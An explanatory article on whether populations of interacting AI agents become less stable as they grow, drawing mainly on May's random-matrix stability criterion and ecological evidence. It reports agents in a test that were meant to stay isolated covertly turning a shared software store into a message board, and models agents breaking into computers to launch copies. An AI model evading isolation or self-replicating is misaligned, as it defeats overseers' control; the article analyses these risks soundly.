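# Does adding more interacting AI agents make an ecosystem less stable?

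## What does it mean for a population of AI agents to be stable?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions over many steps. Most current agents run on a large language model. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) defines an agent as software that uses such a model to plan and carry out self-directed actions towards goals set by humans. An agent population is a set of agents that affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a team. In the most common technical sense, such a population is stable if it returns to its earlier state after a small disturbance.

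Ecologists have argued since the 1950s about whether large communities of plants and animals are stable. In 1972 Robert May showed that communities with random connections tend to lose stability as they gain species. Companies now run thousands of AI agents side by side, which raises the question of whether adding agents also makes the whole system easier to upset. *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a course for researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists among the problems that need work how the number of agents, their objectives and their environment might cause undesirable dynamics.

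### How AI agents affect one another

Some agents work on a joint project. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents took about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 per agent, according to OpenAI figures that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

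Agents can also come into contact without anyone planning it. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test noticed traces of one another in the store they all installed software from. They used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as the evaluation organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

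Markets link agents through prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market among the company's own staff, agents acting for 69 people struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human intervened once trading began. How well an agent did depended on which agent it traded with. In parallel trial runs, sellers using the stronger of two models got $24.18 on average from buyers using the weaker model, and $18.63 from buyers using the stronger one. Commercial versions have followed, such as the marketplace that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched in June 2026, where agents hire and pay each other (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect a vast agent economy to form spontaneously, with few barriers between it and the human one, and they count systemic economic risk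 among the consequences.

### The older view: variety steadies a community

Before May, most ecologists thought that communities with more species were more stable. Charles Elton argued in 1958 that simple communities are more prone to violent population swings and more open to invading species. He noted that invasions happen most often on farmland, where people have reduced the community to a few species. He also noted that plant-eating insects break out readily in northern forests, but he knew of no such outbreaks in diverse tropical ones.

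MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, had already offered a mechanism for stability. He called a community stable to the extent that an abnormal number of one species leaves the others unaffected. When a species becomes far too common, the surplus is spread thinly if many predators eat it, and no single kind of prey suffers much if it eats many kinds. When the species becomes rare, predators that have other food can eat that instead and keep up their own numbers. To measure stability, MacArthur traced every path by which energy moves up the food web, wrote p for the share of energy that follows each path, and computed −Σ p log p. A web with one path scores 0, and a web with four paths that carry equal shares scores log 4, about 1.39.

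The mechanism is plausible, but the formula adds little evidence for it. MacArthur required the score to rise with the number of links, so this rise proves nothing about nature. The formula also leaves out time. It counts the routes energy can take but does not describe how a disturbance travels from species to species and back.

May did follow it, and so reopened a question that had looked settled. In his model, each species returns to its resting level at rate d when left alone, and random links connect the species. S is the number of species, C (the connectance) is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the standard deviation of the links' effects, a measure of their typical strength. A large community is almost certainly stable when σ√(SC) is below d and almost certainly unstable when it is above. The ecologist Stefano Allesina states this rule for d = 1. In this model, adding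 species or links makes a community less likely to be stable.

### Two agents near a fixed point

Two agents that each set the price of the same product for a different shop are enough to illustrate stability. A fixed point is a state that persists unless something disturbs it. Here, it is a pair of prices that neither agent has reason to change. A perturbation is a small push away from that state, such as one agent misreading a cost and charging a dollar too much.

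Write x₁ and x₂ for the distance of each price from its fixed-point value. Left alone, each distance shrinks at rate 1 per day, so that 37% of it remains after a day. This rate is the agent's self-regulation. Now let the agents watch each other, with a for the effect of agent 2's deviation on agent 1 and b for the effect in the other direction:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + a·x₂

rate of change of x₂ = b·x₁ − x₂

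The four coefficients form the interaction matrix, with rows (−1, a) and (b, −1). Mathematicians call it the Jacobian, and ecologists call it the community matrix. Real agents rarely obey such simple equations, but Chen, Wang and Liu (2023) explain in *Stability of Ecological Systems* that a system with smooth curved responses behaves much like its straight-line approximation when the disturbance is small. The test is therefore local, meaning that it can't be used to predict the effect of a large shock.

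Some patterns of perturbation keep their shape while they grow or shrink, and an eigenvalue is the rate at which one such pattern does so. To find the eigenvalues, replace each rate of change with λ times the deviation. The equations become (λ + 1)x₁ = a·x₂ and (λ + 1)x₂ = b·x₁. Multiplying them together gives (λ + 1)² = ab, and so

λ = −1 ± √(ab).

If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small perturbations die away and the fixed point is locally stable. A single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes it unstable. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the approximation does not determine whether the fixed point is stable.

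When a = b = 0.5, each agent follows the other's price weakly. The eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so the fixed point is stable, but the link between the agents slows recovery. Two days after the one-dollar mistake, agent 1's price is still 21 cents too high and has pulled agent 2's price up by 16 cents. Without the link, agent 1's price would be only 14 cents too high.

With a = b = 1.5, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −2.5. Price errors in opposite directions shrink quickly, but a shared rise doubles about every 1.4 days. Four days after the mistake, both prices are about $3.70 too high. Yet either agent alone would still correct its own error at the same rate as before. Gradient Institute's *New report on risks and controls for AI agents* starts from the premise that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system.

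If the links keep the same strength but one sign is reversed, then a = 1.5 and b = −1.5. Agent 1 raises its price when agent 2 does, while agent 2 lowers its price when agent 1 charges more. The product ab is −2.25, so its square root is imaginary and the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.5i. The imaginary part makes the prices oscillate around the fixed point, and the real part, −1, makes the oscillations decay. A full oscillation takes 4.2 days, by which time about 98% of the disturbance has gone. Links of this strength caused the runaway in the earlier case, but here the prices settle because a deviation that travels around the loop returns with its sign reversed and counteracts the original deviation.

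This result may not hold when agents act in turns, as language-model agents often do. In such step-by-step models, each eigenvalue is the factor by which a pattern multiplies per round, so perturbations grow if the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, exceeds 1. Suppose that once a day each agent sets its price purely in response to the other's previous price. The eigenvalues become ±√(ab). The weak followers have a spectral radius of 0.5 and stay stable, while the strong followers have 1.5 and stay unstable. The follower and the undercutter also have 1.5, and their price swings now widen because each responds to a price that the other has already changed.

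### Five senses of "stable"

The companion to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names "Multi-Agent Stability" as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The phrase could mean several things. In mathematics, a system is usually called stable if it returns to equilibrium after a small push, which can be determined from the eigenvalues. May used the word in this sense.

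Stability can also mean that all members survive. This neither follows from local stability nor implies it. A predator and its prey can both survive in endless cycles without either population settling at a steady size. Some researchers use a looser definition. *TerraLingua* (2026), which simulates a world of language-model agents, measures "ecological stability" by how long the population as a whole lasts, even if many members are lost.

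A population's stable state can also be one with no agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that break into computers to launch more agents. In each interval the N agents make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents per existing agent, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members whether or not the attempt succeeds. The expected change per interval is therefore N[κp(N) − μ]. If κ were 0.5 and μ were 0.1, the population would be expected to grow only where p(N) exceeded 0.2. Because collaboration raises p(N) as the group grows, there can be a critical size at which expected gains and losses balance. That size is an unstable fixed point, since the population tends to shrink if it falls slightly below it and grow if it rises slightly above it. Zero is a stable fixed point, and anyone defending the computers would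 want the population to end up there, so whether stability is good depends on which state is stable.

For agents that learn, "stable" often means that each agent's strategy stops changing. A population can be unstable in this sense and still have a steady total output. For example, suppose two agents share 100 jobs a day and never stop revising which jobs they bid for. One might do 80 jobs today and 30 tomorrow, but the other does the rest, so all 100 get done every day.

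Finally, people who build chains of agents want errors to die out. A false claim fades if each agent that accepts it passes it on to fewer than one other, on average. Errors can remain even after the agents' learning settles, because a population can settle on the false claim itself. That state is even locally stable, since the others persuade a lone doubter to accept the claim again. An error of this kind spread on the message board of July 2026, where many agents believed that the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. One agent passed the belief to a newcomer about ten hours after the board began, and agents went on to form large collective projects based on it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

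### From species to agents

Applying ecological results to AI requires deciding what corresponds to a species and which quantity describes its state. The remaining terms follow from those choices.

| What counts as a "species" | State | Link | Interaction strength | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biological species (the original case) | Abundance | One eats, competes with or helps the other | Change in one species' growth when the other becomes slightly more common | Growth slows as its own numbers rise |
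| An AI model | Number of agents running on it | Its agents take computing power or customers from the other model's agents, or help to launch them | Change in one model's growth for each extra agent on the other | Growth slows as its own agents use up resources or become easier to detect |
| A strategy | Share of the population that uses it | Its payoff depends on how common the other strategy is | Change in its spread when the other's share rises slightly | Its advantage shrinks as more agents copy it |
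| An agent that learns | Probability of each action | The other agent's actions alter its rewards | Change in its learning when the other's probabilities shift slightly | A pull back towards default behaviour, for example through forgetting old rewards |
| An agent that reads and writes | Probability that it adopts a given claim | It reads the other agent's output | Rise in that probability when the other adopts the claim | Checking the claim against an independent source |

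Self-regulation is the hardest column to fill. Populations of living things limit their own growth, because more rabbits mean less grass per rabbit, but populations of software agents may not. In the basic model of Crawley and Tanaka, gains per agent after a success and the fraction lost both stay constant however large the population gets, so nothing slows growth once the population passes the critical size. They point out that the model could include a limit if gains fell as computing power ran short, or if losses rose as a larger population attracted more attention. Similarly, an agent that never checks claims cannot correct itself after accepting a false one. The two-agent example assumed a self-regulation of 1, but for AI agents someone has to measure self-regulation or build it in.

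The choice of row also changes what "more agents" means. The 10,000 agents of the Navier–Stokes project, for example, all ran on one internal model. If each agent counts as a species, S is 10,000 and adding an agent raises S by one. If the model counts as the species, S is 1 and adding an agent only increases that species' abundance. May's criterion concerns S, so it applies only to the first kind of growth. Even where it applies, the comparison is limited because copies of one model resemble each other far more than random species do.

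## Why do more species make a randomly connected ecosystem less stable?

May's criterion grew out of computer simulations that Mark Gardner and the cybernetician Ross Ashby published in 1970. They simulated randomly connected systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables, in which every variable would settle down if left alone. As they added links, the systems stayed stable up to a critical number of links and then suddenly became unstable.

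In an earlier round of this work, *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (Gardner, 1968), a computer filled a square table with one row and one column for each variable. Each diagonal entry set how strongly a variable regulated itself, using a random value between 0.1 and 1. The other entries were random effects of one variable on another, between −1 and 1, but Gardner set a chosen share of them to zero to represent absent links. The computer then tested whether the system was stable, which took about 1.25 minutes for ten variables.

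With every link present, 75% of the two-variable systems were stable. The share fell to 55% with three variables, 33% with four, 25% with five and 6% with six. *On the synthesis of general systems* (Weintraub and Makridakis, 1971) later showed that in linear systems the probability of stability falls exponentially with the number of variables.

Removing links restored stability, but larger systems had to lose a greater share of them. For three-quarters of systems to be stable, 37% of the links had to be absent in three-variable systems and 83% in ten-variable systems. The shift to stability was also more abrupt in larger systems. Those with ten variables went from almost never stable to almost always stable once about 85% of their links were absent. These figures are rough because Gardner tested only 100 systems with eight variables and very few with ten.

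Gardner suspected that loops were responsible. Suppose that variable 1 affects variable 2, which affects variable 3, and no later variable affects an earlier one. Variable 1 settles because no other variable affects it. Its effect on variable 2 then fades, so variable 2 settles, and then variable 3 does too, however strong the links are. A disturbance can return to where it began only through a loop, and each added link may close another loop.

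### May's derivation

May wanted a formula for systems too large to simulate. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024), he was inspired by nuclear physics, where Eugene Wigner had reproduced many features of uranium by replacing the exact matrix that governs its energy levels with a large random one. May did the same with an ecosystem's interaction matrix.

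Write xᵢ for the distance of species i from its fixed-point abundance, and aᵢⱼ for the effect of species j on species i. Near the fixed point,

rate of change of xᵢ = −d·xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·xⱼ,

where Σⱼ means the sum over all the other species. With probability C, the effect aᵢⱼ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Otherwise it is zero. The interaction matrix therefore has −d all along its diagonal and random links everywhere else.

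The diagonal can be set aside at first to see how strongly the links alone amplify a perturbation. Each species receives many pushes, some up and some down, which partly cancel. When random numbers with mean zero are added, their variances add, so the expected square of the total push on any one species is σ²C(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_S²). Summed over all S species, the squared pushes come to about σ²SC times the sum of the squared deviations. Taking the square root shows that the links turn a perturbation into a pattern of pushes about σ√(SC) times as large.

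This reasoning works for a perturbation chosen without regard to the links. Eigenvalues belong to patterns that depend on the links, so we need a stronger result, the circular law, to locate them. If we plot each eigenvalue of a large random matrix with a zero diagonal, with its real part on the horizontal axis and its imaginary part on the vertical axis, the points evenly fill a disc around zero with the same radius, σ√(SC).

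Putting −d back on the diagonal moves every eigenvalue to the left by d, as Baron (2026) explains in *Random matrix theory*. The disc is now centred on −d, and its right-hand edge lies at −d + σ√(SC). For the fixed point to be stable, the whole disc must lie to the left of zero, which requires

σ√(SC) < d.

More species widen the disc but do not move its centre, so at some size the edge reaches zero.

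When the radius only slightly exceeds d, few patterns grow. If it exceeds d by 10%, about 1.6% of the disc lies to the right of zero, so in a system of 1,000 species roughly 16 patterns grow while the rest fade. But an ordinary perturbation contains a little of every pattern, so the growing ones eventually dominate.

In step-by-step models where members respond only to one another's previous moves, the disc of eigenvalues stays centred on zero. Its radius is the spectral radius, so the stability condition is σ√(SC) < 1.

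May only sketched a proof, and Cohen (1988) objected that the criteria were erroneous for May's own model. Later theorems supply the conditions that the sketch left open. Terence Tao and Van Vu proved the circular law in 2010 for independent entries with zero mean and equal, finite variance, as *A revisit of the circular law* (2024) recounts. But the law describes only most of the eigenvalues, as *Spectral radius of random matrices with independent entries* (2019) points out. A single eigenvalue far to the right would be enough to make a system unstable. *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix* (2020) closes this gap by proving that, under the same conditions, the largest eigenvalue also approaches the edge of the disc as the matrix grows.

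### How many species the formula allows

Solving the criterion for S gives a limit of d²/(σ²C) species. With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, the limit is 1/(0.25 × 0.1) = 40.

| Interaction strength σ | Connectance C | Self-regulation d | Limit on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 160 |

Doubling the connectance halves the limit on the number of species, doubling the interaction strength cuts it to a quarter, and doubling self-regulation quadruples it. If the community in the first row grew to 160 species and nothing else changed, the edge of the disc would reach +1, and the fastest-growing perturbation would multiply by about 2.7 per unit of time.

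May's formula is exact only in the limit of very large S, but it is a fair match for the small systems that Gardner simulated. Their average self-regulation was 0.55 and the mean square of their links was about 1/3. For ten variables, the formula then puts the switch from stable to unstable at about 9% of links present, against roughly 15% in the simulations. The connectance it allows falls in proportion to 1/S, so the required share of absent links keeps rising as systems grow. Gardner had thought it plausible that this share would level off, perhaps at 90%. With the same self-regulation and link strengths, a stable system of 100 variables could have fewer than 1% of its possible links.

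A system below May's limit may still amplify a perturbation for a while before the perturbation fades. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) describes a stricter test, under which the sum of squared deviations must shrink from the start after any perturbation. The test replaces each pair of effects, aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ, by their average and requires the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links to be below d. For May's random links that eigenvalue is about √2 times σ√(SC), so the stricter limit on the number of species is half of May's. In the example with a limit of 40, every perturbation shrinks from the start if there are up to about 20 species. Between 20 and 40, some perturbations grow before they fade.

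### Why a few strong links matter more than many weak ones

Two communities can have the same average interaction size but very different limits on the number of species. Suppose d = 1. In one community, every possible link has size 0.1 and a random sign, so σ = 0.1, C = 1, and the limit is 100 species. In another, one link in ten has size 1 and the rest are zero. The average size over all possible links is still 0.1, but σ = 1 and C = 0.1, so the limit is 10 species.

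Stability depends on the average of the squared effects, σ²C, which is 0.01 in the community of weak links and 0.1 in the one with a few strong links. Squaring gives large effects extra weight. Ten weak pushes with random signs mostly cancel out, but nothing cancels a single strong push. Estimating a population's stability from its average link would therefore miss the influence of the strong links, which matters most.

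The rule breaks down if the squared effects have no finite average. Suppose the chance of an effect larger than t is t^−1.5, for any t above 1. Most effects are then modest, but very large ones are common enough that the average square keeps growing as more links are sampled. The strongest effect on a member is typically about 22 when there are 100 others and about 464 when there are 10,000. It grows about 22-fold, while √S grows only tenfold. *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix* notes that √S is no longer the right scale when the variance is infinite. If rare links are very strong, σ measured in a small sample may be far too low.

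### What happens to the links when a member joins

The table of limits assumes that C stays the same as S grows, so a newcomer forms links with a fixed share of the existing members. At C = 0.1, a member of a 40-strong community has about 4 neighbours, and a member of a 400-strong community has about 40. With σ = 0.5, the radius of the disc rises from 1 to about 3.2. A population of AI agents would grow like this if they all posted to one board and each read a tenth of the posts, however many there were.

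Now suppose that each member keeps k neighbours however large the population becomes. Since k is about S times C, the condition turns into

σ√k < d,

and S has dropped out. With σ = 0.5 and k = 3, the left-hand side is 0.87 for 40 members and for 40,000. An agent that reads the output of three colleagues and nobody else's would be in this position. As Baron puts it, the average number of interactions per species is what matters, and May had noticed this too.

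The version with k neighbours is only approximate. *Random Matrices* (2007), by Tao and Vu, proves the circular law for tables with few links, as long as the number of links per row keeps growing with the size of the table. The law fails if that number stays constant. A theorem of Gershgorin's, which Patil and Meena (2026) use in *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem*, gives a firmer guarantee for this case but requires weaker links. A system is stable if the sizes of the effects on each member add up to less than that member's self-regulation. With d = 1 and three neighbours per member, the system is stable if every effect is smaller than a third. The guarantee holds for any number of members and any arrangement of links, random or not.

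Well-connected members can also make a population unstable without changing its average number of neighbours. In a large population with σ = 0.15 and d = 1, if everyone has 30 neighbours, the disc has a radius of 0.82 and the fixed point is stable. If 90% of the members have 20 neighbours and 10% have 120, the average is still 30, but Baron's formula for uneven networks gives a radius of 1.16, and the fixed point is unstable. Patil and Meena found that hubs had a similar influence in simulated networks of 2,000 nodes, where a few nodes had far more links than the rest. The eigenvalue that decided stability lay within the range set by the links of the best-connected node.

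Links may also weaken as the population grows. If σ falls in proportion to 1/√S while C stays fixed, the radius stays the same and size no longer affects stability. Baron and many other theorists build this weakening into their equations because it simplifies the mathematics. Their criterion, σ < 1, still depends on the number of species, because their σ is the strength of a single link multiplied by √S. If links weaken faster than 1/√S, adding agents makes the system more stable. This would happen if each agent divided a fixed amount of attention among all the others, because every link would then weaken in proportion to 1/S and the disc would shrink as the population grew.

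### What May assumed

In May's model, as described in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (Caravelli, 2025), the effects of species on one another have mean zero, and every species has the same self-regulation term, −d. May also assumed that the links were independent and that the system had a fixed point.

The zero mean lets pushes cancel, so a much larger community can be stable. In the community where every link has size 0.1, Gershgorin's theorem guarantees stability only up to 10 members. Random signs raise the limit to 100, but if all the links were positive, it would be 11. A non-zero average effect can create one extra eigenvalue outside the disc. Baron shows that this eigenvalue grows roughly in proportion to S, which is much faster than √S. When it crosses zero, the species move away from the fixed point together, rather than swinging up and down out of step with one another as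 they do when the disc crosses.

May's matrices set each effect independently, so the effect of a fox on a rabbit can't be used to predict the rabbit's effect on the fox. Because the signs are random, pairs in which one species gains and the other loses are twice as common as pairs in which both gain (Allesina and Tang, 2012). Other mixtures of relationships have different stability thresholds.

Assuming equal self-regulation is a milder simplification if species differ only moderately. Chen and colleagues report that such differences hardly move the eigenvalues. Large differences can matter because a weakly regulated species responds more to the same disturbance. In a large random system with unequal self-regulation, the average of 1/d² over all species replaces the single value of 1/d². If half the species in the 40-species example had d = 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the average self-regulation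 would still be 1, but the limit would fall to 18. Removing self-regulation from most species is even more destabilizing, and *Heterogeneity among and competition between life stages together extend the stability boundary* (2026) states that local stability is impossible unless a significant portion of species have it.

Perhaps the largest assumption is that a fixed point exists. May never specified how the species grow, eat or die, so the random matrix describes the dynamics near a state that may not exist in any realistic ecosystem. Cui and colleagues consider the purely linear dynamics a major shortcoming, because species in more realistic models can go extinct, and extinctions change the ecosystem that remains. Baron analyses one such model, the generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each species' growth rate depends on the abundances of all the others. Some species die out before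 the system reaches the fixed point. A criterion of May's form still applies, but S is now the number of surviving species.

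## Do real ecosystems follow May's rule?

Bacterial communities that researchers assemble at random in the laboratory behave much as May's rule predicts, but most measured food webs do not. Both kinds of evidence have limits. Ecologists can rarely measure interaction strengths in the wild, so they calculate them from other data, and bacteria in a small plastic well live in simpler conditions than organisms in a forest or a reef.

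### Food webs from the field

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues ran the largest early test in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016). They used 116 published food-web models from seas, fresh waters and land, which record what each group of species eats, its total weight and how fast it grows. From these they calculated an interaction matrix for each food web. They had no data on self-regulation, so they set the diagonal to zero. The largest real part among the eigenvalues then shows how much self-regulation every group would need to make the food web stable. Under May's rule, this amount should rise with the number of species, the connectance and the interaction strength, but it rose with none of them.

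One reason is that these three quantities do not vary independently. Food webs with more species and links had weaker interactions, as expected if only stable combinations last. But interactions were still stronger than May's criterion allows, so this trade-off can't be the whole explanation.

Jacquet and colleagues looked for the rest by scrambling the matrices while keeping S, C and σ the same. Real food webs have many weak links and a few very strong ones. When they replaced the link strengths with values from a bell curve, May's pattern reappeared, and complexity accounted for 64% of the variation in stability. When they instead broke the connection between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator, complexity accounted for 20%. The two effects are connected because each meal enters the matrix twice, as a loss to the prey and a gain to the predator. Such a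 pair counteracts its own deviations, as the follower and the undercutter did in the two-agent example. Randomizing who eats whom made the food webs only slightly less stable and did not restore May's pattern.

A newer test partly supports May. In *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2025) analysed 217 marine food webs with 6 to 81 groups each. Local stability was lower in food webs with more groups and in those with more variable interaction strengths, but connectance had no clear effect. Larger food webs tended to have less variable interaction strengths, which offset some of the destabilising effect of size.

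They also simulated large disturbances by killing organisms at random, then measured how far total weights shifted and how much of the loss the food web recovered within a year. Food webs with a smaller share of their possible links shifted less and recovered more. Larger food webs tended to have a smaller share, which helped them indirectly, but size had little overall effect on either measure.

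The two studies may disagree because Feng and colleagues estimated the effect of size while holding other features of the food web constant. Neither result is decisive, because both rely on models that assume each food web is in balance, and so assume a fixed point, as May did. Modellers also partly choose what counts as a "species", often splitting the fish that people catch into many groups but lumping plankton into a few.

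### Bacteria in the laboratory

Experiments avoid much of this guesswork because researchers can change the interactions and watch what happens. In *Strength of species interactions determines biodiversity and stability in microbial communities*, Ratzke, Barrere and Gore (2020) changed how bacteria interact by changing their food supply. Well-fed bacteria grow more and alter the acidity of their surroundings more, which harms other species.

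To check that extra food strengthened interactions, the researchers grew eight soil species in medium that each of the eight had already used. Medium from species grown on little food usually slowed the next species, and fresh nutrients relieved much of the effect. Medium from species grown on plentiful food often stopped growth completely, and fresh nutrients did not help. The bacteria were poisoning one another rather than just competing for food. When the researchers grew the species in all 28 possible pairs for five days, far fewer pairs coexisted on plentiful food than on little food, and in many cases both species died out.

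The same change upset whole communities from compost, a flowerpot and a backyard. With little food, more species survived and the mixture changed smoothly. With plentiful food, the communities jumped between states with few species, and their total mass, acidity and composition all fluctuated more. A chemical buffer, which resists changes in acidity, reduced the loss of species even though food remained plentiful, so the interactions probably caused much of the loss, rather than the food itself.

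Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues varied the number of species as well in 2022. According to MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?*, they built communities of 2 to 48 species and again used food to strengthen the interactions. In small, weakly interacting communities, every species survived at a steady level. As the researchers added species or strengthened the interactions, some species died out and the rest settled down. When they increased either one further, populations kept fluctuating.

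May's criterion concerns only the loss of a steady state, so it does not describe the middle stage, in which a community loses species but remains stable. In the final stage, communities fluctuated but did not collapse, and MIT News reports that they tended to keep a larger fraction of their species.

In a follow-up, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) made 17 communities, each from 20 species, and gave them all plentiful food. Eight fluctuated and nine settled. May's rule gives the odds of stability for a type of community, so communities this small can be expected to differ even when they start with the same number of species. Between two and nine species survived in each, and the fluctuating communities kept about twice as many as the steady ones.

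The researchers then introduced new species, which established themselves in 8 of 61 attempts on fluctuating communities but only 1 of 60 on steady ones. The fluctuating communities were more diverse, so in this comparison the more diverse communities were easier to invade, contrary to Elton's 1958 argument. But the comparison held the starting number of species and the food supply fixed. When the researchers started with more species or strengthened the interactions, invasion became harder.

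These fluctuations may also depend on the small numbers of every species that Hu and colleagues reintroduced each day to imitate migration. Altieri (2022), in *Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems*, explains that in the corresponding equations a small, steady inflow can keep chaotic fluctuations going indefinitely. Without that inflow, the chaos gives way to slower and slower change.

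Communities with many species can also have several possible end states. In *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms*, researchers assembled about 100 bacterial communities and started each from several mixtures of the same species. Small, weakly interacting communities ended in the same state whatever the starting mixture. With more species and stronger interactions, one community could reach several states, some steady and some fluctuating. Even if such a steady state is locally stable, a large shock can permanently move the community to another state.

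### Wild populations over time

Outside the laboratory, weather and seasons keep disturbing populations, so they may have no fixed point to return to. *Consistent determination of stability regimes in natural ecological communities* (Megías, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a different definition of stability, in which coexistence is stable when a typical species' abundance varies over time by less than its average. When it varies by more, the species spends long periods close to extinction.

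Researchers fitted a model with random interactions and a randomly changing environment to records of eight natural communities. In the safest community, the tropical forest trees of Barro Colorado Island in Panama, a typical species had less than a 1% chance of being extremely rare at any given time. Extremely rare here means below the community's average abundance divided by its number of species. The chance was about 32% in a community of rodents and about half for plankton in two lakes. The forest, gut bacteria, birds and bottom-dwelling fish were all near the boundary between stable and unstable.

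May's measure of complexity does not explain these differences. The model combines S, C and σ into a single term for the variability of interactions, in the same way as σ√(SC). The estimates for this term overlap, at 3.1 to 6.4 for the forest and 3.5 to 6.5 across the lake communities. But the estimated strength of environmental disturbance was about 0.002 in the forest and above 0.9 in the lakes. The disturbance term also absorbs measurement error and anything else the model leaves out, so these figures may overstate the role of the environment. The model also summarizes all interactions by their average and spread, so it can't capture the arrangement of links that Jacquet and colleagues found to matter.

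### How large ecosystems persist

*Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles* notes that most interactions in natural communities are very weak. Replacing a few strong links with many weak ones lowers σ. But in the scrambled food webs, σ stayed the same, and the mixture of many weak links and a few strong ones still helped stability.

A loop of three species shows how this can happen. If each species promotes the next with strength 1, and we ignore self-regulation, the fastest-growing perturbation grows at a rate of 1, the cube root of the product of the three strengths. If the strengths are instead 1.73, 0.1 and 0.1, their average square is almost the same, but the growth rate falls to 0.26, so a strong link does little to destabilize a loop whose other links are weak. In very large random systems only σ matters, but the food webs of Jacquet and colleagues had just 6 to 54 groups,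 and clusters of two to five species often produced the most extreme eigenvalues.

Weak links can also steady populations that are far from any fixed point. McCann, Hastings and Huxel argued in *Weak trophic interactions and the balance of nature* (1998) that weak links damp the cycles in which a predator multiplies, eats its prey down and then starves. For example, a second animal that feeds lightly on the same prey takes some of the food that would have let the predator multiply. But Feng and colleagues cite other work in which a prevalence of weak interactions destabilizes food webs.

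Another explanation is that the communities we observe are the survivors. Species arrive over a long time, and those that upset the community may disappear or drive others out. The remaining species and links are not a random sample of the possible ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, at least 11 of the 20 species disappeared within six days. A stable rainforest with thousands of species therefore doesn't refute May, because it is little evidence of what would happen to thousands of species thrown together at random.

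The way food webs assemble can also produce weak links. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that food webs grow by adding consumers with increasingly broad diets. An animal that eats twenty kinds of prey usually takes little of each, so the share of weak links increases as the food web grows. climatechange.ie's *How diverse microbial communities remain stable* describes a similar trade-off in bacterial communities, which have either few species with strong links or many species with weak ones.

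Animals also change what they eat, whereas the links in May's model have fixed strengths. Suppose a predator divides its hunting equally between two equally common prey, and one prey's population falls by half. If the predator now divides its effort in proportion to abundance, the rarer prey receives a third of it instead of half. Each remaining animal's risk is then a third lower than it would be under an equal split, which helps the population recover. The change in diet acts as extra self-regulation, and including it in a dynamic model represents mathematically the mechanism that MacArthur had described in words.

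Michio Kondoh found in 2003 that this kind of adaptive feeding could reverse May's result in simulated food webs. Species were less likely to persist in more complex food webs when predators did not adapt, but more likely to persist when enough of them did. The reversal is not universal. *Evolution of foraging behaviour induces variable complexity-stability relationships in mutualist-exploiter-predator communities* reports that studies of models and real ecosystems have found that stability falls with connectance, rises with it or does not depend on it.

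### Can stability rise with size even when links are random?

All of these explanations add some biological structure or behaviour to May's model. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, show that none of these additions is necessary. In their model, species compete with random strengths, and stability can still increase with the number of species, depending on how growth and competition vary with a species' own abundance.

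The simplest version has S species that all compete equally:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ − μ·xᵢ^1.5·Σⱼ xⱼ,

where xᵢ is now the abundance of species i, μ is the strength of competition and the sum runs over all the other species. The first term is growth and the second is loss to competition. When a species becomes more common, its losses rise faster than its growth, because the power 1.5 exceeds the power 1.

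At the fixed point the two terms balance, so μ(S − 1)x^1.5 = 1. Differentiating the equation there shows that each species regulates itself at a rate of 0.5, whatever the value of S. The effect of any one competitor is −1/(S − 1), which weakens as species are added because each of them becomes rarer. When one species rises and another falls by the same amount, the eigenvalue is

λ = −0.5 + 1/(S − 1).

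The fixed point is unstable with two species, where λ is +0.5. It becomes stable with 11 species, where λ is −0.4, and more stable with 101, where λ is −0.49.

Random differences between competitors do not necessarily make the community unstable. If the standard deviation of the competition strengths equals their average, and we treat all species as equally common, the disc of eigenvalues has a radius of about 1/√S. The radius is 0.32 for 10 species and 0.1 for 100, both below the self-regulation of 0.5. In this model, stronger average competition makes the community more stable, but greater variation in competition strength makes it less stable.

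May assumed that link strength and self-regulation near the fixed point stay the same as species are added. Mazzarisi and Smerlak drop that assumption and make all effects between species harmful, whereas May's averaged zero. The circular law still applies at each fixed point, but link strength σ now falls faster than 1/√S as the number of species S grows, so the disc of eigenvalues shrinks.

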